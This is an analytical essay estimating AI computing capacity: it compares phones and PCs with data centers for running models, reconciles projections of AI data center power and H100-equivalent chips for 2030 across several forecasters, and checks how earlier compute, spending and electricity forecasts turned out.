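The device totals could easily be off by a factor of two, and other guesses differ by more. The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, puts all the world's computing at around 10 billion TOPS, or 5 million H100e, which is less than Google's AI chips alone provide. At the other extreme, TechRadar's *The 1000 TOPS consumer* reports a forecast that one person's devices could together exceed 1,000 TOPS by 2030. A billion people with that much would together have 500 million H100e.

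On paper, then, devices roughly match the accelerators in arithmetic and bandwidth and hold several times as much memory. But each device has only a little memory, and its owner's apps already use much of it.

### What one phone and one PC can run

During decode, a device serving one user can't write tokens faster than its memory can supply the weights:

*tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

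The example phone has 12 gigabytes of memory, the usual amount in high-end models. If the operating system and apps use half, the rest can hold a model with 10 billion weights at four bits each, plus some context. Current phone memory can send 9.6 billion bits per second over each of 64 data lines, or 77 gigabytes per second in total. For the PC, the table uses Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory.

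| | Phone with 12 GB | PC with an RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest practical model, at four bits per weight | 10 billion weights (5 GB) | 50 billion weights (25 GB) |
| Memory bandwidth | 77 GB/s | 1,790 GB/s |
| Fastest possible decode | 15 tokens per second | 72 tokens per second |
| Devices needed to hold 500 GB of weights | 100 | 20 |

Each token takes about two operations per weight, so at 15 tokens per second, the phone performs 0.3 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of the NPU's 40 TOPS. The NPU spends the rest of the time waiting for memory, so a faster NPU would hardly help.

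A data center avoids this waste by batching requests, but a phone usually has only one user. If all one billion premium phones generated 15 tokens per second continuously, they would produce 15 billion tokens per second. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 can produce 20 billion per second while running a model a hundred times as large with 8,000-token inputs.

Flash storage is too slow to solve the problem. The most expensive phones have a terabyte of it, enough for Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. Those weights still take up 16 gigabytes, and fast phone storage reads about 4 gigabytes per second, so each token would take around 4 seconds.

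### Splitting a large model across homes

Twenty PCs with RTX 5090s could hold Kimi K2.6 between them, each storing a few of the model's layers. The first PC would run its layers and send the result to the second, and so on until the last one produced a token. The last PC would then have to send that token back to the first, because the model can't start the next token without it.

The messages are small, about 14 kilobytes per token, so decode needs little network bandwidth. The delay comes from home routers, internet providers and distance, since light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If each transfer takes 25 milliseconds, twenty transfers take half a second per token. With 100 phones, the transfers alone would take 2.5 seconds per token.

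Splitting each layer across all the machines is worse. In a data center this speeds up decode because every chip reads its share of the weights at the same time, but the chips must combine their results several times per layer. Erdil uses four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop for H100s, so a 60-layer model loses about a quarter of a millisecond per token to communication. At 25 milliseconds per exchange, it would lose 6 seconds per token.

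Prefill does need bandwidth. For an 8,000-token input, each PC has to pass on about 112 megabytes of data, which takes 18 seconds at a home upload speed of 50 megabits per second.

Volunteers have run large models by pooling their computers over the internet. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes Petals, a system that assigns a model's layers to volunteers' machines and recovers when one disconnects. Petals ran Llama 2 (70 billion weights) and BLOOM (176 billion) up to ten times as fast as offloading, in which one GPU fetches weights from the computer's ordinary memory for every token. At one byte per weight, offloading BLOOM over a 32-gigabyte-per-second link takes 5.5 seconds per token, so ten times that speed would be just under two tokens per second. The first Petals paper, from 2022, reported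 about one token per second for BLOOM on consumer GPUs.

The group's total output can be much higher than the output each user sees, because the PCs can serve many users at once. While the second PC works on one user's token, the first can start on another's. If reading the weights adds 0.3 seconds to the half second of network delay, each user gets about 1.3 tokens per second. The twenty PCs have 140 gigabytes left for contexts, enough for 500 users with 8,000 tokens each, so the group could produce about 640 tokens per second in total. A GB200 rack can produce about 400,000, so matching it would take over 12,000 of these PCs, all of which would have to stay connected.

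Speculative decoding can reduce the number of trips around the group because the large model checks several guessed tokens at once. *SpecInfer* (2023) proposes it for models split across GPUs, where the main limit is the delay in passing data at each step. At the usual gain of 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass, each user would get 2 to 2.6 tokens per second. That might be enough for a batch job, but a coding agent that needs 50,000 tokens would take at least five hours.

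### How much work devices could take from data centers

Devices are more useful when each runs a small model by itself, and a good PC can run models that would have been competitive fairly recently. A gaming PC can run Google's Gemma 4 31B at up to about 110 tokens per second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, and OpenAI reported results similar to those of o3-mini, a reasoning model it had released about six months earlier.

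Phones can do much less. Counterpoint Research considers 12 gigabytes of memory sufficient to run a language model on a phone, but the average phone sold in December 2025 had 8.4. Deloitte thinks NPUs are powerful enough only for one-shot tasks such as summarizing an email, and predicts that data centers and companies' own servers will do almost all AI computing in 2026. Long contexts are a particular problem. Kimi K2.6's cache for 128,000 tokens takes up 4.5 gigabytes, nearly all the memory the phone in the example has for its model.

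Phones could also take over only a modest amount of work. If a billion premium phones each wrote 10 tokens per second for half an hour a day, they would average about 200 million tokens per second. That is 4% of the 5 billion tokens per second that Exponential View estimated providers were processing, and a small model needs much less computing per token than most of the models those providers run. Devices might therefore handle a sizable share of simple requests while saving data centers only a few percent of their computing.

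A dedicated home machine could do more. Futurum Group's *How Desktop AI Hubs Could Deflect Over 56.23 TWh* (2026) proposes that households run much of their AI on small computers like Nvidia's DGX Spark, and estimates that these could take over 56 TWh of data center load by 2035. That is about 6% of the electricity the IEA expects all data centers to use in 2030, and would be a smaller share of the larger total in 2035. The DGX Spark has 128 gigabytes of memory, but its memory bandwidth is only 273 gigabytes per second, so a model that uses 100 gigabytes of weights for each token would run at under three tokens per second. Mixture-of-experts models would run much faster because they use only some of their weights for each token.

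AI companies also have a reason to keep their best models off customers' devices, since a determined owner could copy the weights.

### Battery, heat and availability

A phone has no fan and can shed only a few watts of heat continuously. A steady 5-watt load would drain a typical 19-watt-hour battery in less than four hours, and many phones would slow down before then to avoid overheating.

At 5 watts and 15 tokens per second, a phone uses about 0.3 joules per token. A GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 uses about 0.4 joules per output token, including cooling and losses. The phone therefore saves little energy per token, even though its model has a hundredth of the weights. The gaming PC uses far more, almost 10 joules per token if it draws 700 watts while serving one user at 72 tokens per second.

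Phones could run inference for other people while charging overnight, and PCs could do so while idle. But a phone plugged in for eight hours a day is available only a third of the time, and its owner would have to agree to the extra wear on the battery. Data center operators can run their expensive chips around the clock.

### Fewer devices, with little more memory

The memory shortage that limits accelerators is also reducing the number of new phones and PCs. The table compares two forecasts from late 2026, one from IDC, reported in Mediasat's *IDC прогнозирует рост средней цены смартфона в 2027 году до 682 долларов* (2026), and one from Counterpoint, reported in ETV Bharat's *Smartphones Sales To Fall Again In 2027* (2026).

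| | Phones shipped (IDC) | Change from 2025 (IDC) | Change from 2025 (Counterpoint) | PCs shipped (IDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.27 billion | | | about 296 million |
| 2026 | 1.09 billion | −14% | −14% | 255 million |
| 2027 | 953 million | −25% | −19% | 227 million |
| 2028 | 982 million | −23% | −14% | no figure |

These forecasts change quickly. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a larger fall for 2026 than IDC now expects. IDC has since cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

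Most of the lost phone sales would have added little inference capacity. IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027, but iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027. People will also keep their old phones longer, so the number in use should fall much less than sales. The effect on memory per phone matters more, because memory determines how large a model a phone can run. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) reports that high-end phones are settling at 12 gigabytes as 16-gigabyte versions become rarer, mid-range phones are going back to 8, and entry-level phones have about 4. Average memory still rises 10% in 2026, to 8.5 gigabytes, partly because makers are dropping their cheapest models.

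Some makers are reusing old memory chips. TrendForce estimates that reclaimed chips are in 3–4% of phones in 2026 and could be in 7–9% in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce指出DRAM高價常態化推升拆機料 2027年於手機占比達7-9%*. Ubrani and Reith (2026) report that PC makers may also lower specifications to control costs.

Analysts disagree about when this will ease. IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028 and thinks new memory factories will supply AI and servers first. According to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to start falling in the first quarter of 2028 if growth in server shipments slows. Counterpoint thinks phone sales may not return to their old level until 2030. ABI Research's *AI Chipset Shipments Reach 1.3 Billion in 2030* therefore looks optimistic, since almost every phone and PC sold that year would need an AI chip.

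The shortage is moving both memory and work toward data centers. IDC expects makers to ship 314 million fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025. At about 4 gigabytes each, those phones would have used 1,300 petabytes of DRAM. The wafers for that DRAM could instead yield 300 to 400 petabytes of HBM, enough for 3 to 4 million H100e a year. TrendForce reports that phone brands are responding to high memory prices by relying more on cloud services.

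## Why projections for 2030 differ so widely

Published forecasts of AI capacity in 2030 range from 25 GW to 435 GW, and some are in terawatt-hours instead. Much of this spread exists because forecasters count different things. Some count one year's chip production, others count all installed chips, and the electricity forecasts include data centers that do no AI work. When converted to the same unit, the forecasts still differ by a factor of roughly three to four.

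### The forecasts in one unit

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, made the highest forecast. In 2025 it projected 435 GW of AI data centers by 2030, according to *Compute Forecast*, a paper supporting Europe 2031's scenario about Europe's position in AI. *Compute Forecast* itself projects slower growth, from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031.

A preview version of the Europe 2031 forecast gave the AI Futures Project's newer figure as 300 GW by 2030 and extended it along an S-shaped curve to 373 GW in 2031. The final version omits the 300 GW figure but keeps the 373 GW and projects that growth will slow to 1.25 times a year by 2031, which still implies about 300 GW in 2030.

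The revised figure is therefore second-hand. The AI Futures Project published no separate update of its global compute forecast on its blog between December 2025 and early October 2026. Its scenario *AI 2040* (2026) has a supplement on computing, but the scenario is mainly a policy recommendation, not the group's best guess about the future. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence.

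| Projection | Published figure | AI data center capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 version | 435 GW | 435 GW |
| AI Futures Project, revised | 300 GW | 300 GW |
| Europe 2031 | 373 GW in 2031 | about 300 GW |
| Epoch AI, share of electricity | 1.2% of world demand | 60–80 GW |
| Epoch AI, growth rate | 1.6 times a year | about 280 GW |
| IEA | 950 TWh a year, all data centers | 75–100 GW |
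| Enverus | 25 GW of chips a year | about 165 GW |
| Patel's ceiling | 200 GW a year | about 620 GW |

The last column covers whole facilities, including cooling and losses.

### From terawatt-hours to capacity

A year has 8,760 hours, so dividing annual terawatt-hours by 8.76 gives average power in gigawatts. The IEA's 950 TWh is an average of 108 GW. A stock of 300 GW running constantly would use about 2,600 TWh a year, 2.8 times as much.

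Only about 465 TWh of the IEA's total goes to AI-focused data centers, an average of 53 GW. Counting only those widens the gap to nearly sixfold. But data centers don't draw their maximum power all the time, so 53 GW of average use requires considerably more than 53 GW of capacity, which narrows the gap.

The load factor is the ratio of average to maximum draw. Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) cites the property firm JLL, which puts the capacity of all data centers at 103 GW now and 200 GW by 2030. Dividing the IEA's average use by those figures gives a load factor of 54% for both dates. It is low partly because operators fill data centers gradually and often start with a larger grid connection than they need, as the IEA notes. AI data centers may run closer to 70%. At load factors of 54–70%, the IEA's 53 GW corresponds to 75–100 GW of capacity, so 300 GW is three to four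 times as large.

The remaining gap comes mainly from different growth forecasts. The IEA expects a threefold increase over five years, while the AI Futures Project expects a tenfold one. Their starting points are close. The IEA's 465 TWh for 2030 implies 155 TWh in 2025, which corresponds to 25–33 GW of capacity, and Europe 2031 gives 30 GW. Timing explains a little of the gap, because the IEA's figure is an average over 2030 and year-end capacity would be about a tenth higher. Overhead explains none of it, since both figures cover whole facilities.

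The IEA's forecast of capacity additions implies about 140 GW for AI in 2030, which is more than its electricity forecast implies. McKinsey expects AI to account for about 70% of demand for data center capacity in 2030, and 70% of JLL's 200 GW is also 140 GW. Bain (2025) puts the world's total computing requirements at 200 GW as well.

Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) gives a 2030 total in line with the other forecasts, but its 66-fold growth from 2.3 GW makes it look far more aggressive. The 2.3 GW must be based on a very narrow definition, because OpenAI alone had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

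### How much depends on the starting point

Epoch AI's forecast produces two very different capacities. If 950 TWh is about 3% of world electricity demand, then 1.2% is about 380 TWh, or 60–80 GW of capacity at the same load factors. (Elsewhere in the same report, Epoch AI says AI's share could easily reach 2% or more.) But Epoch AI also expects AI's energy use to grow 1.6 times a year. Applying that rate to the chips that vendors had sold by the end of 2025 gives:

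*27 GW × 1.6⁵ ≈ 280 GW*

The second figure is the better guide, because the 1.2% share is based on a much smaller starting stock than vendors had sold. It is also close to the AI Futures Project's revised 300 GW, even though Epoch AI extrapolated trends and the AI Futures Project worked from the supply chain.

The AI Futures Project lowered its growth forecast by more than the drop from 435 to 300 GW suggests. Dean's 2025 forecast put only 15 GW in place at the end of that year, mainly because he expected each H100e to need about 0.75 kilowatts, while the sales estimates imply about 1.35. Reaching 435 GW from 15 GW required 29-fold growth over five years, or nearly a doubling every year. The new forecast starts from 30 GW and requires tenfold growth, or a factor of 1.6 a year.

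The 435 GW figure is also hard to reconcile with Dean's text. His table ends at 62 GW in 2027. At the slower growth rates he gave for later years, and with computing per watt improving 25% a year, the total would reach only about 250 GW in 2030.

### From yearly output to installed stock

Enverus's 25 GW looks tiny beside 300 GW, but it is one year's output and probably counts only the chips. Doubling it to include the rest of the data center gives 50 GW a year. Vendors delivered about 7.5 GW of chips in 2025. If output rises steadily from there to Enverus's figure, the deliveries are:

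*9.5 + 12.1 + 15.4 + 19.7 + 25 ≈ 82 GW of chips, or about 165 GW of data centers*

If chips last five years, the stock at the end of 2030 will consist entirely of chips delivered from 2026 through 2030. Enverus's range of 18–35 GW for 2030 gives 130–205 GW.

Patel's ceiling works the same way. Suppose that chipmakers had 275 EUV machines at the start of 2026, the middle of his range, and that ASML adds 70, 80, 90 and 95 over the next four years. If each year's output depends on the machines in place when the year begins, then at 3.5 machines per gigawatt:

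*(275 + 345 + 425 + 515 + 610) ÷ 3.5 = 620 GW*

Adding 2031 brings the total to about 820 GW, in the middle of the 780–870 GW that Europe 2031 gives as the physical maximum for 2026–2031. No one forecasts this much. It would require every EUV machine in the world to be used only for AI chips from 2026.

### The assumptions behind the remaining gap

The share of EUV capacity that goes to AI accounts for nearly all the difference between the Enverus and Europe 2031 projections. The shares that Haubert reports for Enverus average about 27%. That share of the 620 GW is 167 GW, almost exactly the stock that Enverus's output implies. Europe 2031 uses 50% as a conservative upper bound, which gives 310 GW, just above its implied 300 GW.

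The two projections mostly agree about the machines but differ on whether AI companies will outbid the makers of phones, PCs and ordinary servers. The fabrication evidence favors an AI share above 30%, because the share may already be close to that. AI companies also plan to keep buying quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which would mean growth of about 2.5 times a year if it reaches 12 GW. But some of that growth would come from taking a larger share of the world's chips, so it doesn't show that the total can grow as fast.

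Forecasters also disagree about which input will run short first. Europe 2031 expects limited EUV lithography capacity to cause most of the slowdown, late in the decade. The IEA puts more weight on present shortages of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), power equipment and grid connections. If memory runs short first, AI companies could be unable to use much of the EUV capacity they can afford.

That makes the growth rate of HBM output especially important, and it ranges from 25% to 60% a year in the earlier memory cases. Money also matters, because it determines whether suppliers get the orders that justify expansion.

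### From gigawatts to H100e

At the end of 2025, 20 million H100e needed about 27 GW of data centers, or one gigawatt for every 740,000. New chips do more computing per watt, so computing power grows faster than electricity use:

*growth in H100e = growth in power × growth in computing per watt*

Dean assumed that computing per watt would improve about 1.25-fold a year, while Epoch AI's forecast implies about 1.4-fold. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim that found 1.34-fold growth.

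| Yearly gain in computing per watt | Gain over five years | Growth in H100e if power grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 3.1 | 31 times |
| 1.34 | 4.3 | 43 times |
| 1.4 | 5.4 | 54 times |

A forecast of 270 GW could therefore mean anything from about 600 million to 1.1 billion H100e. The upper end is less likely because it requires these gains in the average chip in use. A fleet always contains chips from several years, and when deliveries slow, older chips make up more of it, so the average improves more slowly.

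### Three scenarios for the end of 2030

To allow for this, the scenarios below add up each year's deliveries separately. All three start with 30 million H100e delivered in 2026, each needing 1.1 kilowatts of data center power, as in the year to June 2026. Computing per watt in new chips then improves 1.34-fold a year. The scenarios assume that at the end of 2030, all chips sold by the end of 2025 have retired and those delivered in the last quarter of 2030 are not yet running.

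In the low scenario, demand falters and deliveries stay at 30 million H100e a year. In the middle one, memory sets the limit. HBM output grows 40% a year, and deliveries grow 50% because designers put less memory on each chip. The sum, in millions of H100e, is:

*30 + 45 + 68 + 101 + 152 − 44 (not yet running) ≈ 350*

In the high scenario, AI companies outbid other buyers for memory and EUV capacity. HBM output grows 60% a year and deliveries grow 80%.

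| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e delivered in 2030 | 30 million | 150 million | 315 million |
| Installed stock | 140 million H100e | 350 million H100e | 570 million H100e |
| Data center power | about 100 GW | about 190 GW | about 290 GW |
| HBM in the stock | 14,000 PB | 30,000 PB | 42,000 PB |
| HBM per H100e | 100 GB | 84 GB | 73 GB |
| Yearly change in chip spending | −23% | +15% | +38% |

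The last row assumes that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. On that assumption, spending in the low scenario would fall by about two-thirds between 2026 and 2030, which would be a severe bust. Flat spending would give about 250 million H100e, between the low and middle scenarios. Heffernan also cites a newer Epoch AI estimate that computing power per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, flat spending would reach the middle scenario, though rising memory prices make the rate harder to sustain.

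The middle scenario needs about a third more power than the 140 GW implied by the IEA's capacity additions, and the high one needs twice as much. On Patel's figures, AI would use about 30% of EUV capacity in 2030 in the middle scenario and about 60% in the high one. The high scenario depends on memory makers, chip factories and power suppliers all expanding quickly. A shortfall in any one of them could leave capacity closer to the middle scenario.

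If computing per watt in new chips rose by only 25% a year, the same stocks would need about 110, 225 and 345 GW. Power would then be more likely to limit the high scenario.

None of the scenarios includes a war or blockade that stops production in Taiwan. Patel estimates that in that case the world might add only 10–20 GW a year, using chips from Intel and Samsung, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球算力成長恐被 EUV 掐住 可能跟不上資料中心擴建速度*. Evacuating TSMC's engineers wouldn't restore the lost output quickly, because EUV machines contain Taiwanese chips.

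## How earlier forecasts turned out

The low and high scenarios for 2030 differ by a factor of four. Earlier forecasts help us judge whether that range is wide enough. Since 2023, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI spending and chip output. Forecasts of electricity use have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low, and promises about particular sites have tended to be too optimistic.

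### Forecasts and outcomes

The ratio in the table is the outcome divided by the forecast, so a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low. Most outcomes for 2026 are estimates because the year's data are incomplete.

| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | AI computing power, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold | 1.1 |
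| Dean, April 2025 | AI computing power, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | 44–51 million sold | 1.1–1.3 |
| Dean, April 2025 | AI data center power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 27 GW | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | AI computing power, end of 2026 | about 60 million H100e | 44–51 million sold | 0.7–0.85 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Largest AI cluster, 2026 | 1 million H100e, 1 GW | at least 0.7 million H100e, 1.1 GW | 0.7, 1.1 |
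| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Yearly AI investment, 2026 | $500 billion | about $730 billion | 1.5 |
| Four cloud companies, early 2025 | Their own spending in 2025 | $320 billion | over $400 billion | about 1.3 |
| Wall Street analysts, May 2023 | Nvidia's revenue in the next quarter | $7.2 billion | $13.5 billion | 1.9 |
| TSMC, July 2023 | Growth of CoWoS capacity in 2024 | about 2-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.3 |
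| TSMC, by April 2025 | Growth of CoWoS capacity, 2024–2026 | 2.6-fold | about 3.5-fold | 1.35 |
| SK Hynix, by April 2025 | Yearly growth in HBM demand | 1.6-fold | about 2.6-fold in 2025, in dollars | 1.6 |
| IEA, January 2024 | Electricity for data centers and cryptocurrency, 2026 | about 800 TWh | about 730 TWh | 0.9 |

Some rows compare slightly different things. Aschenbrenner's $500 billion covers AI investment worldwide, but the outcome is the total capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, including spending unrelated to AI. The SK Hynix outcome includes price rises, so the amount of memory grew less than 2.6-fold.

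### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e was within about 10% of the number sold by the end of 2025. Sales are the right comparison because he added up chips produced, without allowing for installation time. The forecast had looked too high in January 2026, when Epoch AI published its first count, which was incomplete.

Dean made two errors that partly cancelled each other. The first was to put the world's stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million, which implies a starting point of about 6.7 million. The second was to expect the stock to grow only 2.1-fold that year.

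His figure for the end of 2026 will probably be too low. The 2.6-fold yearly growth that Li found implies that vendors had sold about 32 million H100e by June 2026, including about 12 million in the first half of the year. If they deliver another 12 million in the second half, the total will reach about 44 million, or about 51 million if deliveries keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI cautions that the evidence isn't statistically significant and that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of July.

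Dean was much further off on power, because he underestimated how much each H100e would need. He expected 29 GW of AI data centers at the end of 2026, and the true figure is probably around 50 GW.

His forecasts for individual companies were also less accurate than his forecast for the world total. For each company, the table adds the gain he forecast for 2025 to his figure for the end of 2024.

| End of 2025 | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate | Ratio |
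|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 million H100e | about 5 million | 1.25 |
| Meta | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | 0.85 |
| xAI | 1.5 million | 0.6–0.7 million | 0.4–0.5 |

The forecast for xAI relied on the company's announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. Overestimates for some companies offset underestimates for others, which is one reason to trust forecasts of the world total more than forecasts for a single developer.

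Dean was right, on Epoch AI's evidence, that packaging and HBM would be the inputs to run short.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 looks too high. In May, Epoch suggested that computing power would grow about as fast as in 2025, roughly tripling to 60 million H100e. A footnote gave a wider range of two- to threefold growth, and the outcome will probably fall within it.

### Aschenbrenner's clusters

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In it he projected that the largest AI training cluster would grow tenfold every two years:

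| Year | Computing power | Electric power |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100e | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million H100e | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million H100e | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million H100e | 100 GW |

The 2024 row nearly described what existed when it was written. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000-H100e site, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, to September 2024. The 2026 row was a real forecast and held up well. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100e and 1.1 GW and cost $35 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since overtaken it, so the ratio of 0.7 is a minimum.

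The forecast in the 2028 row will be harder to meet. Since 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for electric power every ten months. If those rates continue from New Carlisle's size in mid-2026, the largest site would have about 8 million H100e and 6 GW by mid-2028. A cluster could also span several sites, which would make Aschenbrenner's numbers easier to reach.

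*How did Leopold do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that Leopold was wrong to forecast that open-source models would fade, and leaves two of his other forecasts open. It doesn't count his forecasts of spending and the pace of scaling as errors.

### Spending and supplier guidance

Companies have spent more than they said they would. In early 2025, Amazon announced $100 billion for the year, Microsoft $80 billion, Google $75 billion and Meta $65 billion, a total of $320 billion. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion, about 1.3 times as much. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because Microsoft's figure covered its fiscal year to June 2025 and the IEA may count more than these four companies.

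By 2026 the guidance was closer. In April the IEA cited an expected rise of 75%, which implies a little over $700 billion, close to the four companies' latest guidance.

Analysts made their largest error at the start of the boom. In May 2023 they expected Nvidia's revenue for the following quarter to be about $7.2 billion. Nvidia forecast $11 billion, and its actual revenue was $13.5 billion. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, also underestimated the market. In June 2023 she predicted that data center AI accelerators would be a $150 billion market in 2027. Six months later she raised the figure to $400 billion, and in 2025 Nvidia's data center revenue alone passed $150 billion.

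TSMC underestimated both how much packaging it could supply and how much its customers would want. In July 2023, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, planned to roughly double CoWoS packaging capacity and expected the shortage to ease toward the end of 2024. TSMC expanded faster than that, yet Wei still called capacity extremely tight three years later. Micron also underestimated the market for high-bandwidth memory. In September 2024, it expected the market to reach a little over $25 billion in 2025, but by December 2025 it put that year's market at $35 billion.

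Dean allowed for suppliers' caution by assuming they would beat their plans. Forecasting above suppliers' plans worked well while demand kept exceeding expectations, but it would have failed badly in the memory slump of 2023.

### The IEA's outlooks

In January 2024, the IEA projected that data centers and cryptocurrency would together use about 800 TWh in 2026, with a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh. News reports often quoted the top of the range. Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, so another year of 17% growth would take them to about 570 TWh. Adding the 160 TWh or so that the IEA expected cryptocurrency to use gives a total of about 730 TWh, which is 9% below the central projection and 30% below the top of the range.

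The IEA's projection for data centers in 2030 hardly changed between its next two outlooks, from 945 TWh in April 2025 to 950 TWh a year later. The IEA also found that total growth in 2025 matched its projections.

This is weak evidence that it can forecast AI's share. AI-focused data centers used about 155 TWh in 2025, about 52 TWh (50%) more than the year before. Use by all other data centers grew by only about 18 TWh, or 6%. Slow growth in this larger part can make the total look predictable even when the AI part isn't. The April 2025 outlook projected that electricity use by AI servers would grow by about 30% a year through 2030. That six-year average could still prove right after one year at 50%, but only if growth slows.

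### When the internet was going to use half the grid

Forecasters have greatly overestimated computing's electricity use before. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy could use half within a decade.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked Huber and Mills's estimate item by item and found it about eight times too high. For example, Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, while a real PC and monitor drew closer to 150. Koomey's team later estimated that running and making all the office, telephone and network equipment in the US took about 3% of the country's electricity.

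The forecast failed mainly because Huber and Mills started from a wrong figure for their own time. Dean made the same kind of mistake in the opposite direction when he underestimated the power each H100e needs. An error in the starting figure carries through to every later year, even if the growth rate is right.

A second forecast was too high, by a smaller margin, largely because data centers became more efficient. In 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that American data centers had used 61 TWh in 2006 and could use more than 100 TWh by 2011. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later estimated that they used only about 70 TWh in 2014. Operators had learned to run more work on each server and to cool buildings with much less power, and the recession had slowed construction.

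AI efficiency gains may not hold down electricity use in the same way. Energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, but companies have used the savings to run more demanding tasks. Chips are also in short supply, so a more efficient chip usually adds to the stock instead of replacing an old one.

### The telecom overbuild

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fiber for internet traffic that they believed was doubling every 100 days. The claim came from UUNET, a subsidiary of WorldCom, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs found from the available data that traffic was roughly doubling every year.

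| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 12.5-fold | about 2,000-fold |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 8-fold |

Internet traffic was growing fast, but fiber builders had planned for hundreds of times more of it. Most of the new fiber lay unused, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Satariano and colleagues note that downturns also followed the railroad boom of the 1800s and electrification in the 1920s.

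AI companies have better evidence of demand, since customers already pay for nearly all existing capacity. But the token counts used to estimate AI demand are hardly more reliable than the old traffic figures.

### How announced sites fared

Few announcements give a size and date precise enough to score, but one about xAI's Colossus 1 comes close. When xAI switched on its first 100,000 GPUs in September 2024, Elon Musk said the site would double in "a few months". Epoch AI records 200,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) there in February 2025, five and a half months later. xAI then announced plans for a million GPUs in Memphis. At the end of 2025, its two sites there had about 550,000 H100e.

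An accurate forecast of a site's capacity can still be wrong about who will use it. xAI built Colossus 1, but the site now serves a competitor, Anthropic, which agreed in 2026 to rent all of it.

It is too early to judge Stargate fully, because its deadline is January 2029. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced that they would invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. At $44 billion per gigawatt, $500 billion buys about 11 GW, or 2.8 GW a year if spread evenly. OpenAI's capacity from all suppliers grew by 1.3 GW in 2025, so Stargate fell well short of that pace in its first year. A slow start is normal for sites that take up to two years to build.

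Broader tracking mostly measures how many projects have started, not how many opened on time. The share depends heavily on how firm the plans were to begin with:

| Projects | Progress |
|---|---|
| Data center requests to the Texas grid | about 1% under construction |
| Planned Texas data centers, including those under construction | about 14% under construction |
| On-site gas plants for US data centers | about a quarter started or finished |
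| US data center capacity planned for 2027 | Goldman Sachs expects 60% to open on time |

The first three rows are snapshots, and more of those projects will go ahead later. The last row is itself a forecast. Epoch AI's database of data centers could eventually provide a proper record of delays, but satellite images and permits show little about projects that developers cancel before applying for permits.

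Forecasts that add up announcements are therefore likely to overestimate capacity. Europe 2031 forecasts that European AI capacity will grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031, assuming that developers mostly build what they have announced. It notes that some announced projects won't be built, but that its total probably also leaves out projects that aren't public yet.

Delays at individual sites matter less for the world total. Europe 2031 argues that the supply chain is already making chips at close to its maximum rate, so building more in Europe would mostly change where the chips go. By the same reasoning, if one site opens late, its chips can go to another, unless power runs short nearly everywhere at once.

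### Do the errors run in one direction?

| Type of forecast | Usual error since 2023 |
|---|---|
| Spending and revenue | Too low, by 30–90% |
| Chip and packaging output | Too low, by 10–35% |
| Power for AI data centers | Too low, by up to 80% |
| Electricity for all data centers | About right or slightly high |
| Size and opening date of announced sites | Too optimistic |

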